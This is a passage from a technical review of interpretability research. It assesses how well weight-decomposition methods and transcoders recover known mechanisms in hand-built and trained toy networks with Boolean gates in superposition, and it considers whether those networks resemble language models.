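Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose gradients instead of weights. They compare the network's output on one input with its output on another, randomly chosen input, and compute the gradient of the difference with respect to the weights. They repeat this for many pairs of inputs, then look for a limited set of low-rank directions in weight space such that a few of them can approximately reconstruct each gradient.

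On the storage model with five features, the directions the method found were almost parallel to the true ones, but it left 19% of the gradients unexplained. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the unexplained part to interference between features that are active together.

Chrisman and colleagues next tested the method on circuits that overlap in the weights. They trained a network with ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs to compute fixed linear combinations of its inputs, x → Ax, with the entries of A drawn at random between 0 and 3. Each input affects all ten outputs, so the circuits for different inputs share hidden units and output connections. The method found ten directions, each associated mainly with one input, and left 6.4% of the gradients unexplained. They then multiplied the weights along each circuit to estimate the entries of A, up to a scale factor, and the estimates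 matched the true values with an r² of 0.92.

This is a good result for overlapping weights, but A describes the task the network was trained on rather than what it learned. A linear map through five hidden units has rank at most 5, while a random 10 × 10 matrix almost always has rank 10. The network therefore can't reproduce A exactly, and the r² reflects both its training error and the error of the decomposition. The task also requires no nonlinear computation, and the ReLU at the output has little effect because all the target outputs are positive.

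Two other models have more complex circuits. In one, 30 inputs always switch on or off in groups of five. The method had room for eight circuits, found one for each of the six groups, and left two unused. Without the spare circuits, training often got stuck. In the other, a network with four hidden layers of ten neurons computes the squares of five inputs. The method again found one circuit per input but left 32% of the gradients unexplained. It could use only 10% of the five circuits on average, or half a circuit per example, which probably accounts for much of the error. Computing the squares requires nonlinear computation, but each layer has twice as many neurons as there are functions, so the functions didn't need to share neurons.

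### Networks written by hand

Only a few tests used networks with exactly specified mechanisms. In Appendix B.1 of their paper, Braun and colleagues describe a two-layer network that approximates four functions, each a sum of a sine-like and a cosine-like wave. It takes a number x and four control bits. Each control bit switches on one function, and the network adds up the functions that are on. Every function has ten neurons of its own, usually in both layers.

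The attribution-based method approximately recovered the key, which lists the weights that belong to each function. Most of the weights in each component belonged to one function, but some components also had nonzero weights where the original network's weights were zero. In two cases, a function's output weights from one layer ended up in other components.

This run was hand-picked from many, and small changes to the settings produced very different results. Braun and colleagues suggest that the method may struggle because the network was hand-written rather than trained. They also suspect that their simplicity penalty discourages a component from having only a few weights in a layer. Superposition doesn't cause the failures, because no neurons are shared. If hand-written weights are inherently hard to decompose, hand-built Boolean test networks will have the same problem.

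The Boolean network in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where XOR is exclusive or and each input is +1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons. Two of them, ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(b − a − 1), detect the two ways in which a and b can differ, and the other two do the same for c and d. One neuron in the second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. All nine values, from the inputs to the final answer, have separate directions, so the network contains no superposition.

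The experimenters trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs. In this type of transcoder, a latent in one layer can write directly to the outputs of later layers. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table with eight latents. Four each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly. The other four detected that one of the exclusive ors was false.

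The original network doesn't work this way, because removing its second-layer neuron removes the answer. The lookup table gives the transcoder a lower sparsity penalty because a latent that is already active can write to another layer with little or no added penalty. For n exclusive ors joined by AND, the table needs 2ⁿ latents for the true cases. When n = 10, that is 1,024 latents, while the original network needs only 21 neurons. But the sparsity penalty depends on how many latents are active, not how many exist, so a wide enough transcoder could still learn the table.

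One commenter on the post suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1, since the training data contains every Boolean input and the two circuits agree on all of them. The transcoder would likewise get a perfect score against a function key with only Boolean inputs. To expose the missing step, the key has to include the intermediate values, or the experimenter has to remove components.

### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

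To remove the false latent in his absolute-value example, Olah proposed training the transcoder to match the original layer's Jacobian (the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input) as well as its outputs. In the original network, each output depends only on its own input. On the repeated input, the false latent makes each of the three affected outputs depend on all three inputs, so the two Jacobians differ. Comparing the full Jacobians would take a lot of computation, but comparing their products with random vectors gives an estimate of the difference with much less. When Olah added this difference to the training loss, the false latent disappeared, although the three correct latents were still slightly distorted.

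Olah expects superposition to complicate this remedy, because a neuron that fires for one feature also responds to others. Suppose A and B are the only active features in the small network with 1,681 gates described earlier. Before rounding, the output for A AND B has a derivative of 1 with respect to A and to B, as intended. But the 25 firing neurons also serve 1,000 other gates, which adds 84,000 stray derivatives of 1/25 each. The squares of the intended derivatives add up to 2, and those of the stray ones to about 134. If a transcoder were trained to match this Jacobian exactly, nearly all of what it fit would therefore be interference.

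### Transcoders and the neurons of a language model

Korznikov and colleagues used their sparse transformer to compare transcoders with autoencoders on natural language. One layer of this model has 8,192 neurons, exactly eight of which are active at a time, and each active neuron adds its own 256-dimensional vector to the layer's output. These vectors are the ground truth for the comparison. The neurons do separate jobs, but their output vectors overlap, so a method has to separate them.

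The researchers trained both methods with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time, so either could represent the key exactly. Averaged over the neurons, the closest transcoder latent had a cosine similarity of 0.709 with the neuron's true output vector, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also lower, at 1% of the variance compared with 3.8%. The transcoder still did better when the researchers allowed four or 16 active latents or changed how the methods enforce sparsity.

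Korznikov and colleagues think the autoencoder did worse, despite seeing the output it has to rebuild, because it can settle on convenient directions that rebuild the output well, whereas the transcoder also has to find which inputs activate each neuron. They did not pair neurons and latents one to one, so the scores are somewhat generous. With the same number of evenly spread random directions in the same dimension, the nearest would have a cosine of about 0.24. Both methods did better than chance, but an average of 0.709 still leaves many neurons only partly recovered.

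They also trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate this one. Each of its neurons took over parts of roughly 150 original neurons, so the new layer has both shared neurons and a list of the functions that went into it. It would be a useful next target for transcoders, although its true mechanisms may differ from those of the layer it imitates.

Transcoders for ordinary language models often learn copies of the model's neurons without being trained to. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a latent as a copy of a neuron if its input and output weights both had cosine similarities above about 0.6 or 0.7 with that neuron's. In late layers, such copies typically accounted for about half or more of all latent activations. In Gemma 3 27B, they made up 37% of the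 latents and 83% of the activations.

The copies were also more reliable than the other latents. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with 32,000 latents from different random seeds, about 9,800 latents in one had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of these were copies of neurons. With a million latents, 22,000 had a close match, and slightly less than half of these were copies. In Gemma 3 4B, the copies alone matched the original layer's Jacobian about as well as the whole transcoder did, with an alignment of about 0.3. The other latents had an alignment of about 0.05.

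This could mean that neurons are better units of explanation than researchers had assumed, or that transcoders recover neurons when they fail to recover the real mechanisms. We can't tell which, because the real mechanisms of these models aren't known. Initialization also has a large effect on what a transcoder learns. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized one transcoder with the neurons' input weights, 92% of its latents still resembled a neuron on the input side after training, compared with 11% after a random initialization.

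A hand-built network would distinguish the two explanations. In the small network, a copied neuron has a cosine of only 0.16 with a gate's input weights and 0.20 with the gate's output direction, so the experimenter could easily tell whether the transcoder had learned gates or copied neurons. Copying neurons takes 25 active latents for each active gate, while a correct transcoder needs one, so a strong sparsity penalty should push the transcoder towards gates.

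### The missing test of Boolean gates in superposition

The table sorts the tests by the properties that matter for the Boolean constructions.

| Network | Source of the weights | Boolean gates | Neurons shared between functions | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage model, with or without an identity | Trained | No | No new functions | Braun and colleagues; Bushnaq and colleagues; Chrisman and colleagues |
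| 100 functions on 50 neurons, and deeper versions | Trained | No | Yes | Braun and colleagues; Bushnaq and colleagues |
| Linear combinations through a narrow layer | Trained | No | Shared, but the functions are linear | Chrisman and colleagues |
| Squares of five inputs | Trained | No | Not required | Chrisman and colleagues |
| Four functions with control bits | Written by hand | No | No | Braun and colleagues |
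| Two exclusive ors joined by AND | Written by hand | Yes | No | *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* |
| Absolute values | Exact by definition | No | No | Olah |
| Layer of a sparse transformer | Trained | No | No | Korznikov and colleagues |

In September 2026, Shi and colleagues pointed out the same gap for interference in the weights. The gap exists even though suitable networks are available. The hand-coded network of 557 rotations has a complete record of its circuits, although its errors grow so quickly that it would be difficult to start with.

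The small network with 1,681 gates is a better first target for the stochastic method. Its weight matrix has about 3.4 million entries, and one rank-one piece per gate takes about 7.4 million numbers, so the experiment would need little compute. The method can also represent the correct decomposition. For each gate's piece, v · x is 2 when both features are on and 1 when only one is, so the tiny network that predicts importance can distinguish the two cases. The importance penalty also favours the correct decomposition, because an active gate needs one important piece if the method splits the weights by gate, but two if it splits them by feature.

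Interference would still keep the planted pieces from exactly matching the original outputs. The builder can prevent this by passing each output through the step function from the error correction layer, which turns anything below 1/3 into 0 and anything above 2/3 into 1. With one complete pair and three single features active, interference is at most 4/25, so the step function removes it. The pieces of inactive gates can then be missing in any combination, wholly or in part, without changing the output. An active gate's piece can shrink to 5/6 of its size before the output changes, so its correct importance is about 0.83 rather than 1.

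The two methods that rely on gradients, attribution-based decomposition and the method of Chrisman and colleagues, would not work with the same rounding. The step function is flat once an output is at 0 or 1, so every weight appears to have no effect. Testing these methods requires leaving the outputs unrounded and accepting some interference in the comparison. Flat regions could also slow the stochastic method's training, so that method is worth testing with and without rounding.

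A version of the network without shared neurons would also test Braun and colleagues' suspicion that hand-written weights are harder to decompose than trained ones. If a method fails on that version, superposition is not the cause, and researchers would learn little from raising the number of gates per neuron until they fix the problem.

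## Whether trained networks resemble the constructed ones

Shi and colleagues point out that training may not find suitable weights even when they are proven to exist. A method's score on a constructed network therefore predicts its performance on a trained one only if the two networks are alike in the ways that affect the method. Researchers have analyzed a few small networks trained on tasks close to those in the constructions. Some use sparse codes much like hand-built ones, while others work quite differently, and the difference seems to depend on the task and the loss.

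### Training on every pairwise AND

Newgas trained a layer on universal AND, with m = 100, d = 1,000 and exactly three features active on each input. Each feature had its own input coordinate, and a trainable readout produced the outputs of all 4,950 gates. On any input, nearly all gates have neither feature active, so Newgas weighted the loss to make the three groups of gates, those with zero, one and two active features, count equally.

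In the trained layer, every neuron had a sizeable weight for every feature, unlike in the random-subset design, where most weights are 0. Each neuron's weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of features, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight for both features, B1 only for the first, B2 only for the second, and C for neither. The table shows each class's activations with a bias of 0.05 and no other features active.

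| Active members of the pair | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Newgas estimates that readout variance is of order s²/d in this dense layer and s/(√d log²m) in the sparse design. By this estimate, the dense layer is more accurate as long as s grows more slowly than √d / log²m. The estimate relies on several approximations, but the difference is easy to check for the sizes in the experiment.

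With three features active, a total readout weight of about 3.8 per class gives an average of 1 when both members of the pair are on. In a near miss the average is exactly 0, because A and B1 differ only in their weight for the second feature, as do B2 and C, and that weight has no effect when the feature is off. The scatter is about 0.06 in a near miss and 0.11 when neither member is on. A sparse layer of the same width with p = 0.1, just above its lower limit, has about ten readout neurons per gate, a mean near-miss error of 0.20 and a scatter of 0.13. The dense layer is clearly better here because it averages over all 1,000 neurons and has no systematic near-miss error.

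Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Newgas included in training, also favours spreading a computation over many neurons. The same pattern appeared at almost every width, even in layers with enough neurons for each gate to have its own. When more features were active, from about s = 10, some layers, especially narrow ones, instead learned readouts close to 0.4 times the sum of the two features, which doesn't compute AND.

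The trained first layer is much closer to the random network that Hänni and colleagues analysed than to their sparse design. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed a similar pattern. The two-valued weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor. So most of what the network learned about individual gates was probably in the readout. This makes it hard to score a method that decomposes the first layer's weights, because those weights contain features but hardly any information about particular pairs. A method that looks for components with few nonzero weights could do well on the sparse design but find nothing in the trained layer.

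### Training on a chosen list of gates

In the universal AND task, all pairs of inputs are equivalent. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, instead trained networks on specific lists of gates, and the results look more like hand-built networks. Their main example has 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output. The inputs are divided into eight fixed pairs, and the output should be on when both inputs in at least one pair are on.

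On the neurons that raise the output, the two features of a pair had nearly identical weights. The neurons where both weights are positive form a code for the gate, as in targeted AND. One gate had a code of six neurons, one of which was also part of the codes for three other gates. On the neurons that lower the output, the two features had weights of opposite sign, so these neurons respond, and lower the output, when only one of the two features is on. The hand-built targeted layer also has neurons with opposite signs, because the builder draws the signs at random, but its readouts don't use them.

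Adler and colleagues could also recover the list of gates from the first layer's weights alone. They took the absolute value of every weight and matched each feature with the one whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. This identified nearly all the pairs whenever the network had seen enough examples to generalise. The result is encouraging for reading gates out of trained weights, but the procedure relies on each feature having exactly one partner. In Newgas's layer, every feature belongs to 99 gates, and the procedure would still assign each feature only one partner.

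The main example has twice as many neurons as gates, so each gate could have had its own neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest that the gates share neurons anyway because far more solutions have overlapping codes than separate codes, so gradient descent is more likely to reach a solution with overlap.

To see what happens when a network runs out of room for gates, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons on lists of four-feature ANDs. Errors began when the number of gates roughly reached the number of neurons, and by then each gate had only about two coding neurons. A rough count explains why. About half the neurons raise the output, and about half of their weights are positive, so a network with 32 neurons has about 32 × 32 / 4 = 256 positive weights on neurons that raise the output. Each coding neuron of a gate uses four of these weights, so 32 gates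 can have two coding neurons each. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks don't really achieve superposition.

This doesn't show that training falls short of the constructions, because at these sizes someone building the network by hand would also do best with one neuron per gate. The inputs had four to six active features, which is a lot for so few neurons. With s = 6 and a mean near-miss error of 1/2, the universal recipe for four-feature ANDs would take about 1,300 neurons even with a single readout neuron per gate.

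### A trained network with a mistaken ground truth

The network of 100 ReLU functions on 50 neurons, already used to test two decomposition methods, shows how an assumed ground truth can be wrong. Braun and colleagues had taken its low loss as a sign that it computed all 100 functions. Its loss was below 0.0833 per feature, the average for a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest.

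Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for the advantage. The inputs arrive as random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and these directions overlap slightly. The direct connection that carries x therefore adds a little of every other input to each output. The 50 neurons have to make up for this, so their real target is

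ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. Nobody had intended the second term.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing term also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without the term. Random matrices gave about the same advantage as the original M, and the advantage grew with the size of their entries until that reached about 0.03. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about that much, so the original model happened to be near the most misleading setting. The directions that the neurons read from and write to also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M had its largest positive effects.

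Shi and colleagues note that these are single training runs without error bars, and a solution built by hand from M alone reproduced only part of the trained network's advantage. The mechanism is still not fully known. But removing M is a direct test, and it is hard to see how the advantage could vanish if it came from computing 100 functions. The earlier decompositions may still describe this network correctly, but there is no independent answer to check them against.

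Writing the weights by hand removes most of this risk, but if the inputs overlap, a hand-built layer also receives unintended mixtures of them, and a method may be right to report those mixtures. The builder can make the same check as Bhagat and colleagues by setting the overlaps to zero and seeing whether the planted functions still work.

### The same task with a different loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the direct connection, and with it the mixing term, then trained 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Each input was nonzero 2% of the time. The network learned only half the functions when trained with squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error. Under the fourth power, a few large errors add much more to the loss than many small ones, so leaving a function unlearned raises the loss sharply. Every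 exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

The network that learned all the functions has a simple structure:

- Each feature has a code of five to seven neurons, where its input weight is about 0.34. Its other input weights are about −0.02.
- Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes.
- The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the linear map that comes nearest to undoing them.

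Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations one feature produced and placed them on another feature's code neurons. In every pair they tried, the second feature's output was then the strongest.

The list of codes and three numbers describe the whole network: one input weight for neurons in the code, one for the rest, and a scale for the output. A network built from this description has 1.13 times the loss of the trained one, compared with about 28 times for a network that computes half the functions. The best hand-designed code does about as well, with 1.12 times the loss. It gives every feature five neurons and every neuron ten features, with as little overlap between codes as possible. Random codes without these constraints have 1.90 times the loss. How evenly the codes overlap therefore matters much more than which neurons belong to which feature.

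The number of neuron pairs may help to explain the length of the codes. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs, and 100 codes of five neurons contain 1,000 pairs, so by this count no two codes need to share more than one neuron. With codes of six, the total would be 1,500 pairs, and some codes would have to share at least two neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq set the same limit of one shared neuron on the overlap between small networks.

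This is the strongest evidence that training can produce a solution like one someone would build by hand. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the match with the theory suggestive rather than exact, since the network computes ReLUs of continuous inputs instead of gates. The network also underestimates its outputs by about a fifth, which reduces interference. They can't fully explain why the weights within a code vary, although neurons that belong to more codes tend to have smaller weights. The result also depends on the loss, and language models train on neither of these losses, so it is unclear which of the two solutions is the better guide to them.

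Borobia and colleagues found a similar split between the two losses in 400 small networks. With squared error, a linear readout could no longer separate the worst feature once two features were active. With the fourth power of the error and 400 neurons for 800 features, every feature remained separable with up to 10 active at once. For an untrained random code of the same size, the limit was 8, and the relative advantage of training shrank steadily as the networks got wider. This suggests that people building networks by hand can use random codes as a reasonable stand-in for what this kind of training produces.

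### Rare large errors

Gibson (2026), in *neural networks learn bloom filters*, trained a one-layer ReLU network to take a few words from a large vocabulary and assign equal probability to those words and almost none to the rest. The network also learned sparse codes. Its input weights fall into two clusters, and its negative output weights are in exactly the same positions as its positive input weights.

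Gibson interprets the network as a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for storing a set. Each item has a few random positions in a list, and storing the item marks those positions. An item passes the membership test if all its positions are marked. Items in the set always pass, but an item outside it can also pass if other items have marked all its positions. In the network, the hidden layer subtracts the excess where several words' codes overlap, so each position counts only once, however many words use it.

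When the trained network fails, it gives one extra word about as much probability as the correct ones, like a false positive in a Bloom filter, and otherwise hardly disturbs the correct ones. Its readouts are nearly perfect on most inputs and badly wrong on a few, whereas the usual constructions keep every readout within ε of its correct value. A builder could plant such a mechanism to test whether a decomposition method describes the rare failures correctly. However, Gibson explains the weights only partly and stresses that there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

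### Signs of error correction in language models

All of the networks so far are tiny. Nobody knows the true features of language models, but the theory makes a prediction that researchers can test on them. A deep network that computes in superposition has to remove interference between layers, so it should respond more strongly to a change along a feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of features.

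Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by altering activations at an early layer and measuring the effect near the end of the model. Small changes had almost no effect. They then measured how large a change along two directions, alone and mixed, had to be before the effect passed a threshold. If c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of change along the two directions, their model of the response depends on

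w₁|c₁|^q + w₂|c₂|^q,

where w₁ and w₂ are the sensitivities. If q is 2, mixtures need the same size of change as the pure directions, once one allows for any difference in sensitivity. If q is greater than 2, mixtures need a larger one.

For directions that separate matched prompts, such as sentences with "he" and with "she", the median q was 2.30 in Gemma 2 9B, and five other models gave similar results. Directions from a sparse autoencoder had a median of 2.19, while random directions and other controls stayed close to 2. The difference is consistent but small. With equal sensitivities, a q of 2.3 means an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a change along one direction, compared with 41% larger if each feature had its own independent threshold.

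The true effect may be greater, because the directions are only estimates of the model's features. In a small denoising network with known features, the true directions gave a q of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider whether the model has instead learned a general robustness to small disturbances, or pushes activations back towards a curved surface on which they normally lie. A high q is also not enough to identify a feature, since their preliminary searches found high-q directions that did not otherwise behave like features. The result supports the theory's general picture, but it doesn't show whether a language model contains anything like the rounding layers of Hänni and colleagues.

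### Assumptions that may fail in real networks

The constructions simplify several things at once, and some of the simplifications are easier to give up than others.

The constructions assume that features are either on or off, which Hänni and colleagues list as a limit of their theory. The assumption matters most for error correction, because rounding would destroy any information about how strongly a feature is present. The network of 100 ReLU functions shows that sparse codes don't depend on this assumption. Adler and colleagues likewise describe their trained gates as soft logic, in which the bias is a learned number instead of exactly −1.

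The constructions assume that no input vector has more than s active features. In real data the number presumably varies without a sharp limit. Even in the network with 100 input features that are each active 2% of the time, about one input vector in 65 has six or more active features. A builder can easily generate such vectors, but then has to check which of them the planted gates still work on.

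The constructions assume that all features matter equally. A trained network may well favour important functions, as the early toy models favoured important features, and keep some neurons for the most common ones. This assumption is fairly easy to relax, because a builder can give common gates more neurons.

The hand-built networks use random, independent codes for their features. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 matrices of directions from published models, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from layers of a language model. Even with the best linear readout, the mean squared interference was 0.6% to 20% above the theoretical minimum, compared with at most 0.05% for random codes of the same shapes. Autoencoders fitted to an untrained copy of one model came much closer to the minimum than those fitted to the trained model, so most of the excess seems to come from what the model had learned.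 The directions are estimates rather than known features, but related concepts probably do have related codes in trained networks. A builder could imitate this by letting some features share part of their code, though this would increase interference.

The constructed networks assume that each feature can be read with a fixed weighted sum of activations. This assumption is the hardest to replace because the ground truth itself lists a direction for every feature. If some features of language models are curved, or point in different directions in different contexts, testing a method on a network built from fixed directions can't show how it would handle them.

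### Whether failing the easy case settles the hard one

Someone who builds test networks can answer all these objections with one argument. A constructed network is the easy case for a decomposition method because its features are clean, its inputs are sparse and the builder can generate unlimited data. A method that fails there is unlikely to succeed on a language model, so the test is useful even if the constructed network looks nothing like a language model.

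Predicting failures in trained networks from failures on constructed ones works well when the builder can trace the failure to its cause. Olah's transcoder learned a spurious latent because one input recurred often and the training objective rewarded sparsity. Real text is full of recurring phrases, which is good reason to expect the same fault in transcoders trained on language models.

But a network that is simpler to describe is not always easier to decompose. When Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made some features much more common than others in their artificial activations, which is more realistic, the directions became harder for the TopK autoencoder to recover but easier for BatchTopK. Braun and colleagues also found their hand-written network harder to decompose than some trained ones, although it shared no neurons. A constructed network may be difficult because it is so regular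 that no gate stands out for a method to find first.

The reply also applies only when a method fails. A method can succeed on a constructed network because it relies on the same assumption the builder made. The pairing procedure of Adler and colleagues, for example, succeeds for this reason when every feature has one partner.

Running a method on both the trained network of 100 ReLU functions and its hand-designed counterpart would test how well scores carry over. The two have the same task and size, and their losses differ by only 12%. A third network, with the trained codes but only three numbers for its weights, lies between them. If a method scores the same on all three, the simplifications don't affect its score in this case. If its score changes only between the trained network and the one with three numbers, the cause must be the variation in the weights. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim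 already plan to use their trained network as a ground truth for decomposition methods, and including the hand-designed version would add little work. They would still first have to decide how many mechanisms the output weights contain.
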